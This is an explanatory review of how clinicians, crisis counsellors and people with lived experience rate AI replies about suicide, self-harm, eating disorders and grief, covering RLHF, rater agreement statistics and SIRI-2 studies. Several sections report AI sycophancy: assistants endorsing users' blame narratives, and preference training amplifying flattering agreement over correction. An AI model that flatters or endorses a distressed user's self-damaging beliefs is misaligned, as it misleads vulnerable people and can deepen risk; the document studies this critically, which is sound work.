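# Clinicians and people with lived experience as raters of AI responses to suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and grief

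## Why would anyone replace ordinary raters when the user is in distress?

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on people's ratings of their answers. Many of these people are crowd raters, paid workers with no clinical training whom developers recruit through online platforms or contractors. When a message concerns suicide, self-harm, an eating disorder or a bereavement, some developers and researchers instead ask for ratings from clinicians, crisis counsellors or people who have been through the same thing. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, cite surveys in which more than one in eight American adolescents and young adults, and nearly a quarter of American adults, used language models for mental health support.

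Raters might disagree about this invented example. A man writes to an assistant: "My brother hasn't rung since Mum's funeral. He blames me for not getting her to hospital sooner, and he's right. They'd all be better off if I stayed away." The model produces two candidate replies, and a rater has to pick one. The first reads: "I'm so sorry. You've just lost your mum, and now your brother is punishing you for it. It makes complete sense to keep away from people who make you feel like this." The second reads: "I'm so sorry. Losing your mum and then hearing nothing from your brother sounds very lonely. I can't tell from here what his silence means; some people go quiet when they grieve. When you say they'd be better off if you stayed away, what do you have in mind?"

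A crowd rater might well pick the first reply because it takes the man's side and asks him nothing awkward, whereas the second can seem like a stranger doubting a bereaved man's account of his own family. A clinician has reasons to pick the second. The first reply turns a guess about the brother's motives into a fact while the man is using that guess against himself. It also approves of his staying away without finding out whether "better off if I stayed away" means skipping Christmas or suicide.

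Chi and colleagues built a rubric (a written scoring guide) that shows how two such replies are alike and how they differ. They defined nine behaviours with a clinical psychologist, and two language models scored 8,930 replies that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had written to Reddit posts. The nine behaviours fell into three groups. Soothe covers comfort, calming and affirmation of the user's worth; Reframe covers alternative interpretations, explanation and gentle pushback; Endorse covers agreement with the user's account of causes or blame. Both replies to the bereaved man soothe, but the first endorses and the second reframes. Endorse had a correlation of only 0.04 with Soothe, so a rater can infer almost nothing about endorsement from a reply's warmth. Telling the model to write as a close friend raised both Soothe and Endorse above its default, while telling it to write as a licensed therapist raised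 Soothe and lowered Endorse. Lay raters found the friend and therapist versions about equally helpful.

The clinician objects to the assistant's certainty about things it cannot know, not to endorsement itself. Chi and colleagues grant that someone whose employer has cheated him may need to hear that it was wrong.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary people prefer AI responses that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of an assistant to agree with or flatter its user. In the first, 804 people read about a hypothetical quarrel and an AI reply to it. In the second, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI model. In both experiments, people rated replies that affirmed the user's conduct about 9% higher in quality. Those replies also reduced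 people's willingness to mend the quarrel, by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second. In a later set of studies, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging version of an AI and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected if people had no preference. People who chose it tended to report that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to report that it gave the most useful advice.

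The experiments involved quarrels, though, and Cheng and colleagues deliberately kept the live ones low in stakes. Participants also judged as users or from a user's point of view. The experiments are therefore indirect evidence about a paid rater reading a suicidal stranger's message.

### How a choice between two replies changes the assistant

The rater's choice matters because developers train models on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure. A developer first trains a model to imitate good answers that people have written. Imitation has limits because qualities such as tone and safety rarely have one correct wording, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So the developer collects comparisons and uses them to train a preference model (also called a reward model), which takes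 a message and a reply and returns a single numerical score. The preference model is often a language model with its final output layer replaced by one that produces the score.

The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry formula. For a message $x$ and replies $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, the probability that a rater prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

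This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences in score matter, so adding ten points to every reply changes no prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, cautions that the formula approximates a complicated feedback process and does not imply that human values are a single number.

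Suppose 70 of 100 crowd raters choose the first reply to the bereaved man. The preference model will then put that reply ahead by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85 points. Next the developer trains the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

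Here $\pi$ is the assistant's distribution over replies, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the distribution before this stage, KL measures how far apart they are, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors replies with higher reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the known solution, which multiplies the old probability of each reply by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and rescales. If the assistant used to produce the two replies equally often, then at $\beta = 1$ it produces the agreeing one 70% of the time, the same rate at which raters prefer it. At $\beta = 3$ it does so about 93% of the time, which turns the raters' moderate preference into a much stronger tendency in the assistant.

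Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available preference models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions in which the user had voiced a wrong belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with the models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Selecting the top-scoring answer from larger and larger batches made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. These results may not apply to a message about a brother's silence, because it has no checkable answer as the trivia questions did.

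### Two ways for training ratings to fail a distressed user

A preference model can misjudge responses to a suicidal user's message because it has seen too few messages like it, or because the people who rated responses to such messages applied the wrong rule. More ratings from the same people could fix the first problem but not the second, and most of the case for replacing raters depends on that difference.

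Here $x$ is a message together with its candidate replies, and $y$ is the label a rater gives. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes from $p(x)$ to $q(x)$ while the rule $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. In labelling-function shift, the rule itself changes to $q(y \mid x)$. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines both in this notation and calls the second by its more common name, concept shift.

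Covariate shift would occur if a preference model were trained only on recipes, computer code and travel plans, and teenagers then wrote to the assistant about self-harm in oblique slang. If crowd raters who understood the slang would label the replies well, the model's errors come from its unfamiliarity with such messages. The developer can then fix them by having the same crowd raters label replies to a few thousand of these messages.

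In labelling-function shift, the correct label changes even though the text stays the same. For example, a user writes that she has kept strictly to her eating plan all week and finally feels in control, and the assistant congratulates her. A crowd rater marks the reply as kind and encouraging. An eating-disorder specialist may mark it as harmful, because for some of the people who send that message, the feeling of control is part of the illness. The crowd rater need not have been careless, and may be applying a rule that works for most people on a diet.

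Collecting more ratings from the same crowd does not help the second user. If 70% of crowd raters approve of the congratulation, a sample of 100 estimates that share with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 reduces the error to about half a point. The extra 9,900 ratings measure the crowd's opinion more precisely, but if the reference answer is that the reply does harm, they bring the model no closer to that answer.

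Learning theory contains a general version of this argument. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a bound for models that learn from one population (the source, $S$) and then work on another (the target, $T$):

$$\epsilon_T \;\le\; \epsilon_S + d(\mathcal{D}_S, \mathcal{D}_T) + \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_S|f_S - f_T|,\; \mathbb{E}_T|f_S - f_T|\big\}$$

The error on the target is at most the error on the source, plus the distance between the two sets of inputs, plus the average distance between the two labelling rules $f_S$ and $f_T$. More crowd ratings reduce the first term, and crowd ratings of better-chosen messages reduce the second, but neither reduces the third. This is only an upper bound, but if a model has learned the crowd's rule perfectly, its target error equals the average distance between the crowd's rule and the right one.

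Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, found that the third term of this bound has no definite value where the source and target inputs do not overlap. In practice, this means nobody can state how far the crowd's rule departs from the specialists' on messages the crowd never rated. Chen and Xia address this by comparing each input in one set mainly with its close neighbours in the other. A simpler option for a developer is to have both groups rate the same messages.

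Raters can also share a bias unrelated to clinical knowledge. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that people who rate under sustained stress, or after long exposure to distressing material, may gradually come to reward different replies. Averaging ratings removes random changes in judgement, but not a shift in the same direction that working conditions cause in many raters over months. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but report no new data, and they note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. If the hypothesis holds, hiring clinicians would not obviously help, since reading suicidal messages all day strains them too.

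This argument assumes that the raters and their instructions stay the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgements that people make under particular instructions, time pressure and cultural context, and a developer can change at least the first two. Better instructions might bring the rule that ordinary raters apply closer to the right one without new hires, but this is not guaranteed. When Chi and colleagues gave lay raters an adapted version of their rubric, the raters still missed much of the endorsement that clinically trained annotators had marked.

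### The label gap, and the trouble with its reference

To ask whether crowd raters do worse when more is at stake, one needs a quantity to measure. Let $s$ stand for the stakes, meaning how much harm a bad reply to a message could do. The label gap at stakes level $s$ is the probability that the label a developer collects differs from a reference label, given that the message has stakes $s$:

$$G(s) = P(L_{\text{collected}} \neq L_{\text{reference}} \mid S = s)$$

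The gap is stakes-dependent if $G(s)$ grows as $s$ grows. An overall average can hide this. Suppose, with invented figures, that crowd labels differ from the reference on 10% of everyday messages and 40% of messages about suicide, and that messages about suicide make up 1% of the data. The overall gap is then 10.3%, so a developer who looks only at that number would think the data set is of ordinary quality.

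To measure $G(s)$, someone must assign the stakes before anybody sees the labels. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, where they wrote test messages at low, moderate and high clinical severity, drawing on established instruments such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. Symptom severity is an imperfect proxy for stakes, because a mildly worded message can come from someone in great danger.

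The harder problem is that people dispute what the reference label should be. It could be the majority view of a panel of clinicians, a treatment guideline, the judgement of people who have been in the user's position, or what happens to the user afterwards, which is what everyone cares about. Jafari and colleagues explain that the last option is mostly impractical because consequences unfold over months or years, and the same reply may help one user and harm another for reasons a rater cannot see. Guidelines are hard to apply because their writers had in mind clinicians who care for a patient over time, not a chatbot giving a single reply. A panel does not settle the question either, since the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about most other subjects.

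Crowd labels reflect the judgement of particular people, just as expert labels do, so neither is a neutral reference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that, for preference models in general, pooling comparisons from many raters does not recover a neutral human preference, and that the result depends on whom the developer sampled and how the training combined their answers. A figure for the gap between crowd and expert labels therefore means little unless its author says whose judgement served as the reference.

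### Who the substitutes are

Clinicians are licensed psychiatrists, psychologists, counsellors, therapists or physicians. They should know the signs of risk, the course of an illness and the treatments that work, so they should notice when a kind reply reinforces a symptom. The rubric that Jafari and colleagues wrote for their psychiatrists gives a fair picture of what clinicians look for. It covers the severity and likelihood of any harm, whether the content is correct and relevant, how well the reply shows listening and validation, whether it makes the limits of an AI system clear, and whether it offers a practical next step. When rating, however, clinicians have only a few lines of text, without the patient's posture, manner and history that they would also have at work.

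Crisis counsellors are trained helpline or text-line workers, often volunteers and often without a clinical licence. They should know how to handle a short conversation with a stranger in acute danger, including how to ask about suicide directly, how to keep the person talking, and when to involve emergency services. An experienced psychiatrist may have had very few conversations like this. Counsellors who work by text also use a medium very close to a chatbot's, since they can't see the other person and usually have no second appointment.

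People with lived experience have themselves gone through suicidality, self-harm, an eating disorder or bereavement, so they should notice when a reply that sounds caring to a bystander would sound dismissive to the person receiving it. People who have hidden an eating disorder also know how someone hiding one talks. However, Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour replies that match their own beliefs, and they conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies. They did not test either idea on people with lived experience. Suppose two raters each once believed that their family would be better off without them. One might now recognise the belief as a symptom while the other still half shares it, and they would label the replies to the bereaved man differently.

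Clinicians and people with lived experience are harder to find than crowd raters. But a developer may not need many of them, since Jafari and colleagues cite work in which about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised task. With so few labels, the views of a few experts can strongly influence how an assistant behaves.

### Measuring whether raters agree

Percent agreement, the simplest statistic for comparing raters, is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It overstates how well raters agree when one label is rare. Suppose two raters each flag 10 of 100 replies as harmful, but only 4 replies are flagged by both. They agree on those 4 and on the 84 that neither flagged, so their percent agreement is 88%, even though each rater missed 6 of the 10 replies the other flagged.

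Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters assigned their labels at random in the same proportions. In the example $p_e$ is $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$, so kappa is $(0.88 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or about 0.33. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Weighted kappa, used for graded scales, counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It becomes unstable when a behaviour is rare, so Chi and colleagues had raters record first whether a behaviour was present and only then how strong it was.

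Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Its advantage is that it can handle any number of raters, missing ratings, and both categories and ordered scales. Jafari and colleagues follow a common convention that values of 0.80 and above are good and values below 0.67 are too low to support conclusions.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical ratings such as a five-point scale. It estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies, rather than from differences between raters or from error. Jafari and colleagues use a convention in which values below 0.40 are poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent. The version reported matters because ICC(2,k), which describes the average of $k$ raters, is higher than ICC(2,1), which describes a single rater.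 For example, a single-rater value of 0.30 becomes roughly 0.56 for the average of three.

These statistics all measure consistency between raters, and consistent raters can all be wrong in the same way. If crowd raters reliably prefer the reply that agrees with the user, their kappa will be high. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk conclude that quality checks based on rater agreement will not remove a bias the raters share.

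## Do clinicians and ordinary raters really judge these responses differently?

Researchers usually find that experts and untrained people rate the same supportive replies differently, but the size of the difference depends on what the raters have to judge. Chi and colleagues ran the closest test for AI replies. They took 2,991 Reddit posts from four forums, two for venting and two for asking advice, and had GPT-5.6 answer each post once by default, once as a friend and once as a therapist. Two language models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the replies.

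Nearly all the replies offered some comfort. Each of the three Soothe behaviours appeared in at least 80% of them, and the Endorse behaviours in 19% to 40%. Endorse shifted only slightly, to 0.21 standard deviations above the default in the friend replies and 0.10 below it in the therapist replies. Friend replies were 13 percentage points more likely than therapist replies to state another person's motives, or how things would turn out, as fact, and 7 points more likely to agree with the user about who was to blame. But they were not reliably more inflammatory, so a rater who watches for inflammatory language could easily miss the difference.

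### Lay raters overlooked much of the endorsement

Two raters from a university's professional counselling programme, whom Chi and colleagues call clinically trained, coded 60 of the replies without knowing which instruction had produced them. Then 94 American adults, recruited online through Prolific, each read one post with its three replies and filled in a simplified version of the rubric. Each reply received about three lay ratings. Where both trained raters agreed on whether a behaviour was present, Chi and colleagues compared their judgement with that of the lay majority.

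| | Agreement between the trained raters (kappa) | Reliability of a single lay rater (ICC) | Behaviours present that the lay majority caught | Behaviours absent that the lay majority called absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.29 | 86% | 59% |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.27 | 67% | 80% |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% | 86% |

Lay raters reported a soothing behaviour in 41% of the cases where both trained raters found none, and they missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked.

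But the 60% is based on only 30 instances, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 75%. That range includes the 67% for Reframe, so the study does not establish that endorsement is harder to spot than reframing. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because up to three instances can come from the same reply.

The trained raters also had trouble with endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40 (interval 0.04 to 0.64). The average lay rating agreed with the average trained rating at 0.41, about as well as the trained raters agreed with each other. Averaging removes some noise, so this comparison overstates how well the lay raters did. Still, it is hard to say that lay raters failed to apply an expert rule when two experts applied it so differently. The rubric may have caused some of the trouble. Raters had to use its severity scale only after deciding that a behaviour was present, yet the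 scale's lowest level for treating the user's assumptions as fact is "No endorsement".

On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, lay raters gave the default replies an average of 2.73, the friend replies 2.87 and the therapist replies 2.78. The gap between friend and therapist replies was well within the half-point margin that Chi and colleagues had set in advance for calling them equivalent. Lay raters could tell the versions apart to some extent, naming the right persona 48% of the time against 33% by chance, but this had little effect on how helpful they found a reply.

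A preference model trained on such ratings would neither reward nor penalise the friend style. That is a milder problem than in the quarrel experiments, where people preferred to be agreed with. The result may understate the crowd's preference for agreement, because the friend and therapist replies differed by only about 0.3 standard deviations in Endorse, perhaps too little to reveal a modest preference. Developers mostly collect preferences, but the trained raters recorded behaviours instead of choosing between replies, so nobody knows whether they would have preferred the therapist versions.

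### Experts, crowd raters and language models on the same conversations

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, using 200 conversations in which a human helper responds to a partner with a problem. Three experts, a varying number of crowd raters and three language models answered questions about the conversations, such as how far the helper validated the partner's emotions or gave unsolicited advice. The 21 questions came from four questionnaires, some published and some new, each used on 50 conversations. The experts were three of the paper's authors, who are communication scholars, not clinicians.

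Pairs of experts agreed with a median weighted kappa of 0.58. Agreement with the experts' median rating was 0.60 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.33 for the crowd. (The paper's discussion gives the crowd's figure as 0.20, but the 21 values in its results have a median of 0.33.) The language models were also slightly more consistent with one another than the experts were, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60 against 0.55. The models had help from three expert-scored examples in their prompt, while the experts had little more than a brief overview of each questionnaire.

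Crowd raters gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Leniency alone would not harm training on comparisons, because a crowd that rated every reply one point higher than the experts did would still rank the replies in the same order. It would still lower weighted kappa, so part of the crowd's low kappa may reflect a leniency that disappears when raters compare two replies directly.

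Leniency doesn't fully explain the difference. In 48% of the conversations that the experts judged dismissive, at least one crowd rater thought the helper had validated the partner's emotions or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way, but a conversation could have as many as 11 crowd raters and only three experts, so the crowd had more chances to produce an odd reading. In one conversation, the helper said "we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it turned a personal difficulty into something everyone goes through. One crowd rater took it as validation, another as encouragement to say more, a third as understanding and a fourth as dismissal.

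Gemini's ratings of dismissal agreed with the experts' at only 0.17, little better than the crowd's 0.12 and well below the 0.35 to 0.51 between pairs of experts. A good average over 21 questions can therefore hide poor agreement on a behaviour that matters greatly to someone in distress.

Kumar and colleagues doubt that training would bring crowd raters closer to the experts. In one of the four sets, crowd raters had up to an hour of training, but their agreement with the experts on whether a reply explores the other person's experience was still only 0.51, against 0.74 to 0.84 between experts. On whether a reply expresses warmth or concern, the same crowd raters agreed with the experts at 0.70, which was higher than the agreement between any two experts. The four sets differ in too many ways to tell whether the training contributed to this.

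In another set, the people who had shared their problem also rated how the reply made them feel. If their ratings are the reference label, the crowd came closer than the experts on six of the nine questions, with a median kappa of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues suspect that recipients and crowd raters both gave generous ratings because that is socially expected, which would make their ratings more similar without any shared insight into the reply.

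### How trained and untrained people judge replies to a suicidal person

Most of these conversations concerned ordinary troubles. To assess replies to suicidal people, researchers have long used a questionnaire called the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory, which some papers call the Suicidal Ideation Response Inventory. In *Assessing Paraprofessional Competence With the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory*, MacInnes and Neimeyer tested the original 25 items on 155 people aged 13 to 75, who had to pick an appropriate reply to a suicidal client. Skilled people soon reached the top of the scale, so Neimeyer and Bonnelle published SIRI-2, a revision with finer scoring, in 1997.

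SIRI-2 has 24 remarks by hypothetical clients, each followed by two possible replies from a helper. In one item, the client doubts that anyone cares whether they live or die. One helper observes that the client seems isolated, and the other asks why the client thinks nobody cares any more. The person taking the test rates every reply from -3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). If $r_i$ is the rating of reply $i$ and $e_i$ is the average rating from a panel of suicidologists (specialists in suicide), the score is

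$$\sum_{i=1}^{48} |r_i - e_i|$$

Lower scores are better. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) gives 12.9 as the lowest possible score. The minimum is presumably above zero because people rate in whole numbers and the panel's averages are fractions.

Wheatley (2000) reports in *College Students' Responses to Suicidal Communications* that, in the 1997 validation, undergraduates with no training in suicide intervention scored 70.4 on average and master's-level trainees scored 47.8. That works out to an average difference from the panel's rating of about 1.5 points per reply for the students and about 1 point for the trainees, over 48 replies. People who took the test twice, two weeks apart, got very similar scores (a correlation of 0.92).

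McBain and colleagues collected scores from many later studies. The table shows a selection, with Wheatley's figure for undergraduates added for comparison.

| Who took the test | Score | Score after a course in suicide intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates without training | 70.4 | |
| School staff, United States | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Master's-level counsellors, United States | 54.7 | 41.0 |
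| Front-line health workers, United Kingdom | 56.8 | 46.4 |
| Doctoral students in clinical psychology, United States | 45.4 | |
| Experienced crisis-line volunteers, Belgium | 47.5 | |
| General practitioners, Belgium | 51.1 | |
| Psychiatrists, Italy | 55.7 | |
| General practitioners, Italy | 91.1 | |

A professional licence predicts these scores poorly. The Italian general practitioners were further from the panel than the untrained undergraduates, and American school staff were closer to it than Italian psychiatrists. The studies took place in different decades and languages, so the table isn't a reliable ranking of professions, but it gives developers reason to test clinicians on this skill before hiring them as raters.

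Training specific to suicide looks more useful, though not always. The counsellors and the British health workers improved by more than 10 points, while the school staff improved by 3. Coohey et al. (2021), in *Validation of the Suicide Counseling Skills Inventory*, cite several evaluations of a popular two-day course in which scores on a version of the inventory did not improve. Either the course taught these people little, or the inventory doesn't measure what they learned. Cotton and Range (1992), in *Reliability and Validity of the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory*, tested the original version and found that its items were consistent with one another but that its validity was only modest, although trainee teachers improved with instruction and experienced crisis volunteers outscored inexperienced ones.

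Lack of sympathy does not seem to explain why untrained people score badly. Wheatley divided 158 students into three groups and asked one to imagine how the suicidal person might be feeling before rating the replies, but that group scored no better than the others. The mistakes people make on the inventory also suggest that they lack knowledge more than kindness. Neimeyer and Pfeiffer's *The Ten Most Common Errors of Suicide Interventionists* examined the responses of 121 medical residents and 94 counsellors. Most were generally competent, but their most common errors included superficial reassurance, inadequate assessment of suicidal intent and advice-giving. The agreeing reply to the bereaved man makes the first two of these errors. In *Personal and Professional Factors and Suicide Intervention Skills*, Neimeyer, Fortner and Melby found that counsellors with more training and more experience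 of suicidal clients did better, while those with a personal history of suicidality did worse.

All these scores measure distance from one panel's ratings, so they cannot show that the panel was right. McBain and colleagues point out that users of the test don't know how many years of clinical practice the panel's members had. The panel gave its ratings in the 1990s, so someone who follows newer practice could lose points for it.

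In mid-2024, McBain and colleagues gave SIRI-2 to three language models that newer ones have since replaced. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7, ChatGPT-4o 45.7 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.5. All three were more lenient than the panel, rating replies 0.6 to 0.9 points more appropriate on average. Yet they put the replies in much the same order as the panel, with correlations of 0.96, 0.93 and 0.81. As with the crowd raters in Kumar and colleagues' study, some of this leniency would cancel out if the models chose between two replies.

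Later testing has shown that changing only the wording of the prompt can shift a model's total SIRI-2 score, so a single score is weak evidence of how well a model judges responses. In 2026, Chi and colleagues used two models as judges, and these agreed with the average of the trained raters at 0.63 to 0.72 across Soothe, Reframe and Endorse, but the posts were about everyday distress. McBain and colleagues caution that a model may be able to judge other people's replies to a suicidal person without being able to write good ones.

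### Does the gap grow with the stakes?

The studies so far find a gap between trained and untrained people at several levels of danger. Kumar and colleagues' conversations were mostly about everyday problems, including 50 about work. Chi and colleagues' posts came from forums where people vent about frustration, hopelessness or their appearance, or ask for advice on jobs and relationships. Some of those writers may have been desperate, but venting doesn't by itself indicate a crisis. SIRI-2 covers only clients who are depressed and suicidal. Nobody can tell from these results whether the gap changes as the danger increases, because each study used its own questions, raters and scale, and a kappa of 0.33 can't be compared with a distance of 1.5 points.

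To find out whether the gap between lay and expert raters grows with severity, a study would have to vary severity and collect ratings from both groups at every level. Several studies vary severity but don't collect both sets of ratings. Jafari and colleagues wrote messages at three levels of severity, but only psychiatrists rated the replies. *Evaluating a Consumer LLM for Suicide Risk Response Calibration* (Keskin, Park and Bozkurt, 2026) examined how well Gemini 2.5 Flash adjusts its responses to the level of suicide risk. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions study finds* describes a study in which clinicians graded questions about suicide by risk and two researchers recorded whether three chatbots answered them directly. All three withheld direct answers to every question in the highest risk category, while ChatGPT and Claude answered all of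 those in the lowest.

No study found so far measures lay and expert labels across levels of severity, so it is unknown whether the gap depends on the stakes. There are indirect reasons to expect that it does. Some mistakes, such as failing to ask about suicidal intent, can only happen when the stakes are high, and the SIRI-2 research suggests that people need training to avoid them. In Chi and colleagues' data, GPT-5.6's replies to venting posts also contained 0.31 standard deviations more endorsement than its replies to requests for advice. If lay raters overlook the same share of endorsement everywhere, they will overlook more of it in total where users are more upset.

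But the gap might also stay the same or shrink. An explicit statement that someone intends to die could make almost anyone cautious, and crowd raters may know that a good reply should take it seriously and point to help. Wheatley describes a 1977 experiment by Cowgell in which 83 college women listened to a taped interview with a troubled young woman and replied as if speaking to her. Those who heard a version in which she said she wanted to kill herself became more anxious and were more likely to mention death or suicide in their replies, but they offered the same kinds of help and were equally able to form a plan. Cowgell studied what people say, not how they rate what others say, but the result does not suggest that ordinary people's judgement fails when suicide comes up.

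A developer could justify paying for expert raters even if the gap between expert and crowd raters were the same for every subject. If crowd raters wrongly approve 20% of bad replies whatever the subject, their mistakes would do little harm in conversations about holiday plans but might lead to a death in conversations about suicide. If the gap were wider for more serious subjects, the developer also couldn't assume that a gap measured on everyday messages, where ratings are cheap and nobody has to read anything distressing, would be the same for a crisis.

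### A study that could measure it

Researchers could start by writing sets of messages that describe the same situation at low, moderate and high severity. A separate panel of clinicians would confirm the levels before anyone rated a reply, which is difficult. In *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, five clinicians sorted invented journal entries by suicide risk and agreed with one another more on the entries they felt confident about. Researchers should keep the messages that clinicians find hard to place and analyse them separately, since expert raters may be most useful for these messages.

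Crowd raters and clinicians would see the same messages under the same instructions, each with two replies, one of them flawed. They would say which reply is better and whether either could do harm. The flaw would be obvious in some pairs and subtle in others. Otherwise, the high-severity replies might contain cruder mistakes, and that alone would make the gap between the two groups seem to shrink.

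The analysis has to allow for disagreement among the clinicians themselves. Let $p_C$ be the share of crowd raters who would call a particular reply harmful, and $p_E$ the share of clinicians. The probability that a randomly chosen crowd rater and a randomly chosen clinician disagree is

$$D_{CE} = p_C(1-p_E) + p_E(1-p_C)$$

Suppose that 80% of crowd raters call a reply harmful at every level of severity, while 95% of clinicians do so at low severity and 80% at high severity. Then $D_{CE}$ rises from 23% to 32%. The gap seems to have grown with the stakes, although the crowd hasn't changed and the two groups now hold identical views. The remedy is to subtract the average disagreement within each group, where $D_{CC}$ is the probability that two crowd raters disagree and $D_{EE}$ the probability that two clinicians do:

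$$D_{CE} - \tfrac{1}{2}(D_{CC} + D_{EE}) = (p_C - p_E)^2$$

In the example, this quantity falls from 0.0225 to 0, which correctly shows that the groups have converged. To estimate it, a study needs at least two raters from each group for every reply.

The study would also have to be larger than most existing ones. Suppose the share of raters who call the flawed reply harmful differs between crowd and clinicians by 10 percentage points at low severity and 25 points at high severity. Researchers would need roughly 350 independent judgements from each group at each severity level to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level. In practice they would need more, because ratings of the same message tend to be similar. Even so, 700 clinician judgements at three minutes each would take about 35 hours in total.

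## How are clinicians' judgements collected and turned into something a model can learn from?

Before clinicians can spend 35 hours judging replies, researchers have to recruit them, check their qualifications and decide what to show them. The studies described here tested chatbots rather than trained them, but the clinicians' labels would also suit training. *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) suggests using its labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

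### Finding and vetting clinicians

A clinical licence doesn't show that someone can judge a chatbot's reply. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked for both the licence and this ability when they recruited clinicians to help build a test of how chatbots treat users aged 13 to 17. Their open call required a clinical licence and experience of treating adolescents, and it drew more than 100 applications. The study lead and a psychiatrist interviewed 19 applicants and hired seven after a paid trial of drafting and reviewing test scenarios. Five more clinicians joined through earlier research collaborations. Such a trial takes time, and the people who run it may favour applicants who judge as they do.

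Li and colleagues hired 100 mental health professionals through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and checked each person's education, credentials or experience. The group held 32 types of licence and degree, so no single clinician's habits could dominate, but each person rated only 20 replies and had little chance to improve. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) relied on three experts with psychiatric training to assess ten replies to each of 1,000 conversations, so the 70,000 ratings in the human half of their data set reflect the views of only three people.

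Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, recruited 27 doctors through the platform Prolific and checked their licence numbers against professional registers. This confirmed that the raters were doctors, but not that they knew much about mental illness. Of the ten who named a specialty, six were family doctors, three were non-specialists and one was an anaesthetist. None reported being a psychiatrist. Given how badly the Italian general practitioners did on SIRI-2, a developer should ask what kind of clinician provided a label.

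Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 43 volunteers, including three trainees, for *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* through mailing lists for mental health professionals. Of these, 38 had treated a client with suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the past year. Using volunteers saves money, but people who volunteer to test a chatbot may already have firm opinions about chatbots.

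### Writing the test messages

Mock and colleagues had their clinicians fill in a form for each scenario, covering the teenager's age and circumstances, the help available, an opening message, facts to reveal later and what a safe reply should include. A second clinician checked that the age, wording and level of risk sounded realistic. A language model then played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. At certain points the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy differently. If the chatbot suggested telling a parent, for example, the teenager agreed in one copy and refused in the other. This turned 106 scenarios into 983 versions, and comparing the versions shows how the teenager's behaviour affects the chatbot. However, no adolescents checked the simulated messages, and clinicians mostly know teenagers as patients.

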